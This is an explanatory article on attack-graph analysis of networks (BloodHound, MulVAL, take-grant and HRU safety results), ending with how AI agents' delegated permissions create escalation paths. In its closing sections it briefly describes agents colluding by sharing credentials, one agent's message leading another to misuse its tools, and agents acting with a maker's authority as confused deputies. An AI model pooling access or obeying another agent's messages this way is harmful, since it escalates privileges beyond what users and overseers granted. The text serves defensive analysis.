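Repeated scans find more sessions, but the results also accumulate sessions that have since ended. According to SpecterOps, BloodHound records when it last detected each link, so users can check how old the evidence for a path is. Discarding old sessions removes some false paths but also hides routes that will reopen when people log in to the same machines again.

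The map also includes false paths that firewalls block, because the data SpecterOps lists for its Windows collector do not include firewall rules. Robbins thought in 2017 that the vast majority of organisations had no internal barriers of this kind. If he was right, few paths were false for this reason then, but the error grows as an organisation divides up its network.

The tool's assumptions can also be wrong. BloodHound used to draw a link for remote desktop access whenever a user belonged to the relevant group on a machine. Some links were false because the user also needs a separate right on that machine. The collector now checks for the right, but only if it has administrator access to the machine. A collector for Microsoft's database servers, documented on pkg.go.dev, includes six kinds of link that its developers describe as possible but "not guaranteed" attack paths. Searches follow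 them unless the user turns them off.

Missing data can also lead defenders to fix the wrong thing. SpecterOps' *Privileged Collection in SharpHound* describes two groups of attack paths that lead to Tier Zero. From directory data alone, the first group appears to expose the domain to more accounts. The collector then reads the machines' own lists of administrators and finds that one computer at the start of the second group gives every user in the domain administrator rights. This makes the second group the greater risk, but a defender who relied on the directory would have started with the first.

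## Steps that need several conditions or may fail

A link in the simple attack graph has one starting node, so it can only represent a step that requires control of one thing. Many steps require more. A second login check stopped Storm-0501's intruders even though they apparently had valid credentials. Firewalls have a similar effect, since a stolen credential is useless to someone who can't connect to the machine that accepts it.

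Suppose the organisation in the example network puts its domain controller (DC) behind a firewall that accepts connections from only two machines, a backup server (BACKUP) and a gateway for remote staff (GATE). To control DC, an intruder now needs Dana's credential and control of either machine. Ana can still obtain Dana's credential from FILES, but she can't control BACKUP or GATE, so her reach falls from six nodes to five. The simple graph would wrongly keep DC in her reach because of the link Dana → DC. Deleting that link would also be wrong, because an intruder with Dana's credential and control of BACKUP can still take over DC.

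BloodHound's combined links don't solve this, because they require one account to hold both rights, and here the credential and the connection come from different places.

### Graphs with "all of these" and "any of these"

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) describes a logical attack graph, which can represent both kinds of requirement. Some of its nodes are facts, such as "the intruder controls BACKUP". The others are steps, each connecting the facts it needs to the fact it establishes. A step works only if all the facts it needs are true. A fact that an intruder can establish becomes true if any step leading to it works. The remaining facts describe the network's setup and come from scanning tools.

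The domain controller in the example has one requirement of each kind:

- Control of DC requires all of these: Dana's credential and a connection to DC.
- A connection to DC requires any of these: control of BACKUP or control of GATE.

In the paper's example, an intruder controls a web server and wants to alter the files on a file server. The intruder could use either a flaw in the file server's software or its overly permissive sharing settings. Both routes depend on control of the web server, so an administrator can block both by protecting it.

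### Applying rules until nothing new follows

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced a program that works out what an intruder can do in a network. It starts with facts about the network and a set of general rules. One rule has three conditions: a machine runs a certain service, the service has a flaw that gives an outsider control, and the intruder can connect to the service. When all three hold, the program adds the fact that the intruder can run programs on that machine. Another rule then adds the fact that the intruder can connect to every machine the captured one can contact. These new connections may meet the first rule's remaining condition on other machines, so the program has to apply the rules again.

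Let *F*₀ be the set of facts known at the start. Each round produces a larger set:

*F*ₖ₊₁ = *F*ₖ plus the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in *F*ₖ.

If every rule had a single condition, this process would be the search for reach described earlier. The process ends when a round adds no new facts. This always happens eventually because the list of machines and accounts is fixed, so the number of possible facts is finite. The general problem that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved undecidable has no such limit, since new users and objects can appear along the way.

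Ou and his co-authors tried the 2005 version on a real network with hundreds of users. It found software flaws that allowed a violation of the organisation's security policy, and the administrators fixed the problem. The test shows that the method can find something useful, but not how many attack paths it missed.

The 2006 paper also shows why the method can handle large networks. The rule with the most possible applications involves two machines, one that the intruder controls and another that the first can contact. A network of *N* machines has about *N*² possible pairs (about a million for 1,000 machines), so the number of steps and the size of the graph grow no faster than *N*². In tests on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, the running time grew somewhat faster than *N*² in the worst case, partly because looking up facts in a larger table took longer.

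### One node per fact instead of one per state

Earlier tools produced much larger graphs. In a 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), Sheyner and colleagues used a program that checks every state a system can reach. Each node in their graph is a state of the network, which records whether each condition is true or false, so a network with *n* conditions can have up to 2ⁿ states.

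Much of this growth comes from the order of events. If an intruder can take ten independent steps in any order, there are only ten facts to establish, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of steps already taken and 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. A state graph has a node for each combination and a path for each order, although all the paths end in the same state.

An intruder may be able to reach far fewer states than the worst case allows. Sheyner and colleagues' small example had two machines behind a firewall and 91 yes-or-no conditions, which allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states. The intruder could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about five seconds. Adding two machines and four kinds of attack raised the number of conditions to 229 and the number of reachable states to 6,190, and building the graph took two hours. Most of that time went on an inefficient part of the tool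 that the researchers were still improving, but the trend was discouraging for anyone with hundreds of machines. When Ou, Boyer and McQueen ran the tool on ten machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million links.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) avoids the explosion in graph size by assuming that no step an intruder takes interferes with another. Under this monotonicity assumption, an intruder never loses access once gained, so the order of the steps doesn't matter and the graph needs only one node per condition. The larger example then needs at most 229 nodes, compared with 5,948 in the state graph.

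The time needed also has a modest limit. If there are *A* conditions and *E* possible steps, each round before the last makes at least one more condition true, so there are at most about *A* rounds. Each round takes at most about *A* × *E* checks, so the total is at most about *A*² × *E*. This can be large, but it doesn't double with every added condition.

### When access doesn't last

Some attacks clearly break the monotonic assumption. Ammann and colleagues mention one that occupies a network port on an intermediate machine, so the intruder can't use that port for a second attack, and another that stops the service that let the intruder in. They argue that neither matters much in practice, because the intruder can switch the port back and forth between the two attacks, and someone who controls a machine can usually restart its services. Their research centre had been writing formal descriptions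 of attacks for more than a year without finding one for which the assumption was less plausible than for these two.

The assumption is harder to defend for credentials. Dana may change her password, or her login ticket may expire, before the intruder gains control of BACKUP. The intruder then meets each of the two conditions at some point but never both at once. A monotonic model would still count DC as within the intruder's reach.

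All such errors overstate what an attacker can do. Any sequence of steps that works when access can be lost also works when it can't, provided that no step depends on something being absent. A monotonic model with complete data therefore includes every real attack that its rules can describe, along with some that would fail because the attacker would lose access they still needed. This makes the model more useful for showing that a target is out of reach than for estimating how easily someone could reach it.

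In *Automated Design of Network Security Metrics*, Pope, Morning and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of credential expiry by simulating an automated intruder on 40 days of real logins from Los Alamos, involving 10,044 users and 15,779 computers. The intruder started on a random computer and collected the credentials stored there. It could enter another computer only if one of those credentials was already active on it because of a genuine login. When each computer kept its ten most recent credentials with no time limit, the intruder captured an average of 29.8% of the network within an hour. When computers deleted credentials that had gone unused for an hour, the average was 17.5%. The intruder never lost a captured computer, but its access to new ones depended on which credentials were active at the time, which a graph without times can't represent.

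Detection is a bigger omission. Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder may be caught partway through, but leave this out of their model. A stealthy attack requires that no alarm has sounded, and a monotonic model doesn't allow conditions about something that has not happened. A state graph can include the alarm as a yes-or-no condition, and Sheyner and colleagues used this to find every attack that reached a database server without setting off the alarm. The monotonic model can show what an intruder can reach in a large network, but questions about timing or stealth need a more detailed model of a smaller network.

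### Pooled access

Steps with several conditions also change what happens when two parties combine their access. Let *R*(*S*) be everything within reach of a set *S* of starting points. In the simple graph, combining two sets adds nothing:

*R*(*S* ∪ *T*) = *R*(*S*) ∪ *R*(*T*).

Every attack path in that graph begins at a single node that belongs to one of the two parties, and that party could therefore have followed the whole path alone.

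This no longer holds when a step has several conditions, because each condition can come from a different party. Suppose Ben runs the organisation's backups. He administers BACKUP, where nobody else has logged in, and has no other access. The table lists what each round of applying the rules adds.

| Round | Ana alone | Ben alone | Ana and Ben together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DESK | BACKUP | DESK, BACKUP |
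| 2 | Omar | Connection to DC | Omar, connection to DC |
| 3 | Helpdesk | – | Helpdesk |
| 4 | FILES | – | FILES |
| 5 | Dana | – | Dana |
| 6 | – | – | DC |

Ana can reach five nodes alone and Ben can reach one. Together they can reach seven, because Ana supplies the credential and Ben supplies the connection. The seventh node is the domain controller. In general,

*R*(*S* ∪ *T*) contains *R*(*S*) ∪ *R*(*T*), and it may contain more.

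An intruder who captures both accounts gains the same combined reach as two people who conspire, and so do two AI agents that share credentials. An audit that checks the reach of one account at a time would find nothing wrong with either Ana's or Ben's. Checking pairs quickly becomes a lot of work, since 10,000 accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and some steps may need three parties. It is usually easier to start from an important target and work backwards through the graph to see which conditions would all have to be met.

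### The chance that an attack succeeds

A logical attack graph shows which attacks are possible, but an administrator with limited time also wants to know which are likely. One approach is to give each condition a probability and combine them. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities:

P(all) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

For "any of these", it is easiest to work out the chance that every option fails and subtract it from 1:

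P(any) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

Suppose an intruder has a 0.5 chance of obtaining Dana's credential. The chance of getting a connection to the domain controller is 0.9 through BACKUP and 0.6 through GATE, and the three events are independent. It is tempting to calculate the chance of success for each route and then combine the two:

BACKUP route: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

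GATE route: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

Either route: 1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.30) = 0.615.

This answer can't be right. Both routes need Dana's credential, so the chance of success can't be higher than the 0.5 chance of obtaining it. The mistake is to treat the routes as independent, which in effect gives the intruder two separate attempts at the credential. The correct calculation counts the credential once:

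0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.6)] = 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48.

The error grows with the number of routes. If the organisation kept adding gateways, the first method's answer would approach 1, while the correct answer would stay below 0.5.

*Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example. An intruder has to complete one step and then any one of five others, and each of the six has a 0.5 chance of success. The intruder's overall chance of success is about 0.48, but treating the five paths as independent gives 0.76, because it ignores the first step they share. The researchers found that in graphs of real networks, paths to the same target were rarely independent and often shared steps.

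Ignoring a shared condition can also make an attack look less likely than it is. If the intruder needed both connections, perhaps because two servers each held half of an encryption key, multiplying the probabilities of the two routes would give 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. But one credential works for both, so its probability of 0.5 should be counted only once. The correct probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27, twice as high.

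In a graph with loops, a careless calculation can also use a node's probability to raise that same probability. In the example network, control of Omar's account leads to Helpdesk, Helpdesk leads to DESK, and DESK leads back to Omar. The calculation would use the chance of controlling Omar's account to increase the chance of controlling DESK, then use that to increase the chance of controlling Omar's account again. Homer and colleagues designed their method to prevent this.

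### Where the probabilities come from

Homer and colleagues take their input from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The standard rates each flaw separately, and their method combines the ratings across a network. They concede that the true probabilities are "virtually impossible to obtain", so any input is an imprecise estimate. They argue that when the calculation has a clear meaning, users can at least trace a strange result to a bad estimate or a wrong assumption.

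The ratings also apply only to software flaws, which are just part of what an intruder needs. Dana's session on the file server isn't a software flaw, so an estimate of the chance of finding her credential there would have to come from something else, such as records of how often she logs in and for how long.

Homer and colleagues define the chance of exploiting a flaw for an attacker with certain skills and resources, so an estimate made for one kind of attacker may be wrong for another. A graph with these numbers combines what an attacker could reach with how well they can carry out the steps. Their result does not include how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

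Some published probabilities are only illustrations. The Sheyner paper in Longstaff and Wing's report calculates the chance that an intruder reaches the database server undetected, using detection rates that the researchers assigned arbitrarily. The intruder's best plan began with a step that had an 80% chance of setting off the alarm, and the remaining steps were unmonitored, so the plan had a 20% chance of success. Monitoring the traffic between the two machines reduced this to 2.5%, while monitoring the database server itself reduced it only to 16%. This is a sensible way to compare two defences, but a buyer could rely on the answer only if the detection rates were roughly right.

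### Tests against real and simulated attacks

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists spent 48 hours attacking the networks of eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in total. The researchers gave MulVAL the network layouts and the results of a commercial scanner for known software flaws, and it predicted which machines an outsider could completely control.

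| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the teams took over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if MulVAL had classed it as impossible to compromise. This was partly because the scanner had missed the flaws that the teams used on all 34 of the machines they took over in that group. But when the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still got 27 of the 34 wrong. It assumed that a flaw open to attack over the network would give an intruder only an ordinary user's rights, while these flaws gave full control. With both errors corrected, it predicted at least 39 of the teams' 40 successes.

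The corrected results don't fully establish that the tool works, because the researchers made the corrections after seeing which flaws the teams had used. They also tried a looser test, which required only that MulVAL find that an intruder could gain some control of the machine. With the missing flaws added, all 40 captured machines met this test, but so did the vast majority of the machines that the teams had failed to capture. A list of nearly every machine is little help to an administrator deciding what to fix.

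The 74 machines that MulVAL classed as possible but the teams didn't capture are weaker evidence against MulVAL. The teams had two days and used only publicly available tools, so a longer or more skilled attack might have captured some of these machines. The networks were also unusual. Some machines hadn't been updated for a decade, and simulated users opened every attachment. Sommestad and Sandström still expect similar tools to do about as badly, because those tools depend on the same kind of scan. Their result applies less to BloodHound, which reads permissions and logins instead of looking for software flaws, although missing data can make its output wrong too.

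The exercise tested yes-or-no predictions, not probabilities. Pope and colleagues tested numerical scores, but only against their own simulated intruder. They used an automated search to find formulas that use a graph of one day's logins to predict how much of the network the intruder would capture. The search used the first 30 days of data, and they tested the formulas on the last ten.

A formula developed for computers that kept ten credentials had an average error of 6% of the simulated result under that policy, but 61% when computers deleted credentials after an hour. The formula developed for the one-hour policy had errors of 11% under that policy and 15% under the ten-credential policy. A third formula, developed for both policies, did worse than both of the others under either policy, with errors of 72% under the one-hour policy and 28% under the ten-credential policy. An accurate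 score for a network could therefore become badly wrong after a change in how long its computers keep credentials.

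## Whether the spread of rights can be decided in advance

The attack graphs described so far start from a fixed set of machines, accounts and permissions. In most systems, people and programs can also change the permissions by sharing files, creating accounts and letting others act for them, and each change may make further changes possible. Access-control theorists therefore ask whether a particular person or program could ever obtain a particular right, given the current rights and the rules for changing them. They call this broader question the safety problem. No single procedure can answer it for every system, but many systems have rules simple enough to check.

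### The access matrix and its commands

Harrison and colleagues represent a system's rights as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (an active party such as a user or running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one subject can have rights over another. The cell *P*[*s*, *o*] contains the rights that subject *s* has over object *o*.

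Rights change only through commands. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then carries out a fixed list of operations. It can't check that a right is absent. There are six kinds of operation: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object.

In the paper's example, whoever creates a file owns it, and the owner can let anyone read, write or execute (run) it. The command for sharing the right to read is:

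confer-read(owner, friend, file): if *own* is in *P*[owner, file], enter *read* into *P*[friend, file].

Sam creates two files, Code and Data. He lets Joe run the first and read the second, which produces this matrix:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | – | – | own | own |
| Joe | – | – | execute | read |

Joe can't pass on his right to read Data, because only the owner can do that and no command transfers ownership. But under the 1976 definition, a system is unsafe for *read* if that right could ever enter any cell that lacks it. This system is unsafe because Joe can create his own file and let himself read it. Harrison and colleagues proposed a way to turn a question about one particular object into this broader one, but Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that it doesn't work. They proved that the narrower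 question, about one subject, one object and one right, is also undecidable.

The answer also depends on whom the owner trusts. Sam, who owns Data, can let anyone read it, so a useful test has to exclude his future actions. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the test. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) object that other people may still use a trusted subject as an intermediary. They therefore keep trusted subjects in the matrix and exclude only the commands those subjects would start.

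### Why no general procedure exists

A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is whether a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, will ever enter a chosen final state. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head positioned at one cell. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its rules have the form "in state *q*, on symbol *X*, write *Y*, change to state *p* and move one cell left".

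Harrison and colleagues showed how to build any Turing machine out of access rights:

- Each cell of the tape that the machine has used is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject at the head's position.
- A right named *end* marks the last subject.

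Suppose the tape contains *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and the head is at the second cell in state *q*. The rule quoted above becomes a command that checks whether the first subject owns the second and whether the second has *q* and *X* over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives the second subject *Y* over itself and gives the first *p* over itself. When the head moves beyond the last cell, a different command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

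At most one command can run at any time, so the system of rights simulates the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine enters that state. A procedure that solved the safety problem for every system could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

Harrison and colleagues also proved the stronger result that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no procedure can decide safety from every starting matrix. This follows because some Turing machines can imitate all others. Even a procedure written for one particular system may therefore be unable to decide safety in every case.

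A search can still find a leak, if there is one, by trying longer and longer sequences of commands, but if there is no leak, the search may never end. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) describes a method meant to make the search more productive. It works out which commands supply the rights that other commands need, then uses those dependencies to choose the sequences to try. Amthor adapted the method to SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux. Such a search can show an administrator exactly how a right would leak, but it can't certify that a system is safe.

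### Restrictions that make the question decidable

Researchers have tried to find out which features of the commands cause the difficulty. The table combines results from Harrison and colleagues with later ones that Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

| Restriction on the commands | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything | No |
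| They never delete or destroy anything, and each checks at most two rights | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything, and each checks only one right | Yes |
| Each carries out only one operation | Yes |
| They never create subjects or objects | Yes, but possibly very slowly |

The case with one operation per command is too restrictive for most real systems. Even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. If a command could only create the file, nobody would have any rights over it. With this restriction, the number of commands needed for a leak has a limit. For a system with *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects, UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) gives a limit of

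*g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1.

The file-sharing matrix has four kinds of right, two subjects, and four objects, including the two subjects. A system of that size with one operation per command would have a limit of 4 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 61.

The lecture defines a leak as a right entering a cell that didn't contain it at the start. Under the 1976 definition, the cell only has to lack the right just before it enters, so deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. The original proof left out deletions without accounting for this case. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, and its conclusion still holds.

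The question is decidable for systems that can't create anything, because the matrix has a fixed size. Each possible right is either present or absent in each cell, so there are at most 2^(*g* × *s* × *o*) matrices to examine. For the small file-sharing matrix, that is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Every real system has a limit on how many accounts and files it can hold, so the question is always decidable in principle, though not necessarily practical to answer.

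The calculation becomes much easier if the commands can't delete anything either. Every useful command then adds at least one missing right, and the file-sharing matrix can hold only 32. The rule-based attack graphs of the previous section are easy to analyse for the same reason.

### The take-grant model

The safety problem can be decidable even when subjects can create new subjects and objects without limit. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) shows that safety can be checked quickly in one such system, the take-grant model. This model has fixed rules, whereas Harrison and colleagues allowed any set of commands.

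The model is a graph in which the nodes are subjects and objects, and each link shows the rights that one node has over another. Two of the rights, *take* and *grant*, allow other rights to spread. There are four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over a node can copy any right that the node has.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over a node can give the node a copy of any right the subject has.
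- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up any of its rights over another node.

Suppose subject *x* can take from subject *y*, and *x* has the right to read a file *z*. The link between them seems to help only *x*, since *y* has no right to take anything from *x*. But if both cooperate, *y* can also obtain the right to read *z*:

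| Step | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* | Creates a node *v*, with take and grant rights over it |
| 2 | *x* | Takes the grant right over *v* from *y* |
| 3 | *x* | Grants *v* the right to read *z* |
| 4 | *y* | Takes the right to read *z* from *v* |

The new node works like a shared folder where *x* can put rights and *y* can take them. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) covers the reverse case, in which *x* can grant rights to *y* and wants a right that *y* has. Here *x* creates the shared node and gives *y* the grant right over it, and *y* then puts the wanted right there for *x* to take.

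Between cooperating subjects, a take or grant link therefore works in both directions. When every node is a subject, a subject can obtain a right over *z* if some node already has that right and a chain of take and grant links connects the subject to that node, whichever way the links point. A search can test this by visiting each node and link only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

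This gives a different answer from a reachability search in an attack graph. Suppose Ana can take rights from Omar, and Omar can take rights from Dana. A search that follows these links forwards shows that Ana can obtain Omar's and Dana's rights, but Dana can't obtain any of theirs. If all three cooperate, however, each can obtain every right that any of them has.

Direction matters again when a path passes through objects, because objects can't carry out any of the steps. Two users who can both take from a file can't exchange rights through it if neither can grant to it. If one can grant to it and the other can take from it, they can exchange rights in both directions. The general test, which still runs in linear time, therefore groups subjects that have direct take or grant links to one another, then checks whether the paths between groups match one of the patterns that let rights pass.

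The test still works when subjects can create nodes, because a new node is at first linked only to its creator. A new node can help pass rights between subjects who already have a usable connection, as *v* did, but it can't connect subjects who had none. In the Turing machine construction, by contrast, each new subject extends the tape and allows further computation.

Because the model is so simple, its results apply only to systems whose rights move in the way it describes. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can help find security flaws in existing computer systems, but only with suitable extensions.

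### When an owner refuses to share

The sharing test assumes that everyone cooperates. If *x* refuses to share the right to read *z*, the derivation stops at its third step. Here *y* has no other way to get the right, because *y* can't take from *x* and nobody else can give *y* the power to do so. If *y* had the right instead, *x* could take it without *y*'s help. The direction of the link between them therefore matters only when one of them won't cooperate.

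Snyder defines theft as obtaining a right when none of its original holders grants it to anyone. For a subject that doesn't already have the right, theft is possible exactly when the subject could obtain the take right over some node that has it. A computer can check this in linear time too.

The definition of theft lets owners help in any way except granting the right being stolen, and everyone else may cooperate fully. In one of Snyder's examples, the theft can succeed only if the owner grants the thief a different right, which the thief then uses to obtain the one the owner wanted to keep. Snyder allows this because a thief could trick the owner into taking part. Since the definition allows so much cooperation, a negative result is strong evidence of safety within the model, but a positive result may depend on help that a real thief wouldn't get.

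Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects who must act to transfer a right. In an example from the UC Davis lecture, *x* wants a right that *e* has, and the transfer needs four active subjects:

1. *e* grants the right to *d*.
2. *c* takes it from *d* and grants it to *b*.
3. *b* grants it to *a*.
4. *x* takes it from *a*.

Nodes *d* and *a* only hold the right temporarily, so the four that must act are *e*, *c*, *b* and *x*. An intruder would have to control or deceive all four. An audit of pooled access would also have to consider these four accounts together to find the transfer.

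Access can spread even when nobody's rights change. Bishop points out that showing someone a document gives them the information without giving them the right to read the file, and he adds separate rules for such flows. These flows matter for credentials because a password is information. If Omar copies Dana's password into a file that Ana can already read, Ana can log in as Dana.

### Networks that can grow

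A map of the current network can leave out access that depends on creating something new. Suppose the organisation in the example network requires two help-desk accounts to approve any change to the domain controller. Omar is the only member of the help desk, so a search of the current accounts shows that he can't approve a change alone. If he is allowed to create accounts and add them to the help-desk group, he can create a second account and approve the change with both.

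The model would give the right answer if it included the rule for creating accounts and had room for one more account. In other systems the attack might need two extra accounts, or a thousand. There is no general way to calculate how many extra accounts would be enough, because if there were, a finite search could settle every case and the safety problem would be decidable.

Change over time also matters in practice. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied the permissions of automated accounts in one large organisation's system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. He reports lasting patterns of escalation that an analysis of a single moment can't detect. One snapshot is therefore an incomplete record of what the accounts can gain, although this doesn't make the system undecidable.

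Harrison and colleagues compared their result to one about grammars for programming languages. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, meaning it allows some text to have two structures. But many useful grammars pass a test that proves they are unambiguous, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes it. System designers can likewise choose rules for which a test exists.

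Several such designs allow new subjects and objects to be created. Li and Tripunitara call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own resources. They studied an early scheme by Graham and Denning in which every object has an owner and every subject except one has exactly one owner. Their procedure decides safety in time that grows with the cube of the input's size, even though users can keep adding subjects and objects. Bishop's *Hierarchical Take-Grant Protection Systems* (1981) restricts the take and grant rules so that every graph they can produce is secure.

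Many organisations assign rights through roles, such as nurse or accountant, and let certain administrators change who has which role. If a proof about who can gain which role covers exactly 1,000 users and 150 roles, it may no longer apply once another user is added. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) presents a procedure for checking which roles users can gain that works for any finite number of users and roles, even if the number isn't known in advance.

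Bishop describes another decidable design, in which an account can never have more rights than the one that created it, and creation can't run in a circle between different types of account. For example, an employee's account could create a service account, which could create a temporary account for a single job, but neither the service account nor the temporary account could create an employee's account.

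*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that privileges shrink each time an AI agent passes a task to another agent, which is close to the first condition. It also suggests rules about which permissions an agent may pass on. Shrinking privileges does not by itself satisfy Bishop's second condition, so a designer who wants to rely on his result would also have to restrict which types of agent can create which others. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) likewise avoids the general problem by covering only registered kinds of resource.

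Predicting what an agent will do with its access is a separate problem. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no procedure can predict in every case whether a language model connected to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the safety problem for systems that can't create anything. An organisation could therefore know exactly which rights an agent can obtain and still be unable to predict which programs it will run.

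## How an AI agent's permissions join the graph

When an AI agent opens a file or changes a setting, the system checks the identity the agent presents, which is often not that of the person who made the request. An employee might get an answer from an assistant that draws on records only the assistant's builder may open. A list of the employee's permissions would omit those records, but an attack graph can include them if it has a node for the agent, links from the people who can direct it, and links to the identities it can use.

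SpecterOps' July 2026 release maps Microsoft's agents in this way, and the company has invited customers to apply for a beta version. Shamir (2026) explains the links in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*. The post uses simplified examples and gives no figure for how many organisations have such paths. Since SpecterOps sells the product, the post is better evidence of how these paths arise than of how common they are.

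### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent's links in the graph depend on which identity it uses. It may act with the authority of the person invoking it or of the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls its maker. It may also use a service identity, either its own or one shared across a project.

| Authority used | Links | Who may gain access |
|---|---|---|
| The person invoking it | Agent → user | Whoever controls the agent |
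| Its maker | User → agent → maker | Everyone who can direct the agent |
| Its own identity | User → agent → agent identity | Everyone who can direct the agent |
| A project's identity | User → any agent in the project → project identity | Everyone who can direct any of the project's agents |

The first arrangement gives users no new access. According to Microsoft, an agent called with a user's token obtains further tokens for that user, within the permissions that the user or an administrator has agreed to. But while the agent holds Ana's token, someone who took over the agent could act as her within those permissions. The link therefore runs from the agent to Ana, just as a login link runs from a machine to the user logged in there.

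The second arrangement is available in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. A maker can connect an agent to another service with their own credentials, and the agent then uses those credentials for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns that this could lead to "oversharing of data or capabilities". A maker may still have an ordinary reason to do it. Duffy (2026) wrote on a Microsoft support forum that he wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests, through an agent that used his own read-only access. He solved the problem by selecting "maker-provided credentials". In August 2026, Microsoft gave administrators a way to block this option, but the block is off by default, according to itelio's copy of the announcement.

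An agent with its own identity has only the rights that administrators assign to it, although everyone who can direct the agent may benefit from them. Rights spread further when agents share a project identity. If five agents share one and only one of them needs to change a customer database, the right still belongs to the shared identity, so control of any of the five may be enough to change the database. Shamir describes this risk in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications. SpecterOps' graph doesn't yet include Foundry's agents, so it can't show the whole path.

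### The confused deputy

Programs that act for one person with another's authority caused trouble long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

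Users could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change this file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

Every part of the system had followed its rules. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own right to the directory and the rights of the user who ran it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there.

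Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not have passed one for the billing file without already having access to it.

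An agent that uses its maker's credentials can be confused in the same way, because the request comes from the user but the connected service checks only the maker's rights. The agent is also less predictable than the compiler, because a language model selects its actions based on free text. Capabilities would still help if the surrounding software fixed which one each request could use. If the model made that choice, it might use the maker's capability for a task that should have relied on the user's.

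The deputy can also act for another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which one agent's message leads another to misuse its tools. In an attack graph, this adds a link from the sender to the agent that acts on the message.

### An assistant in the example network

In the original example network, Ana can reach the domain controller because Omar has a session on her desktop computer. If the organisation ends that session and stops him from logging in there again, the link DESK → Omar disappears and Ana can reach only DESK.

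Omar now builds an assistant, HELPER, so that colleagues can get routine support without waiting for him. He connects it with his own credentials and lets Ana use it. This adds two links:

- Ana → HELPER, because Ana may invoke the assistant;
- HELPER → Omar, because the assistant acts as Omar.

The link to Omar is an acts-as link, which shows that an agent or automated process carries out actions under another identity. Ana's path is now

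Ana → HELPER → Omar → Helpdesk → FILES → Dana → DC.

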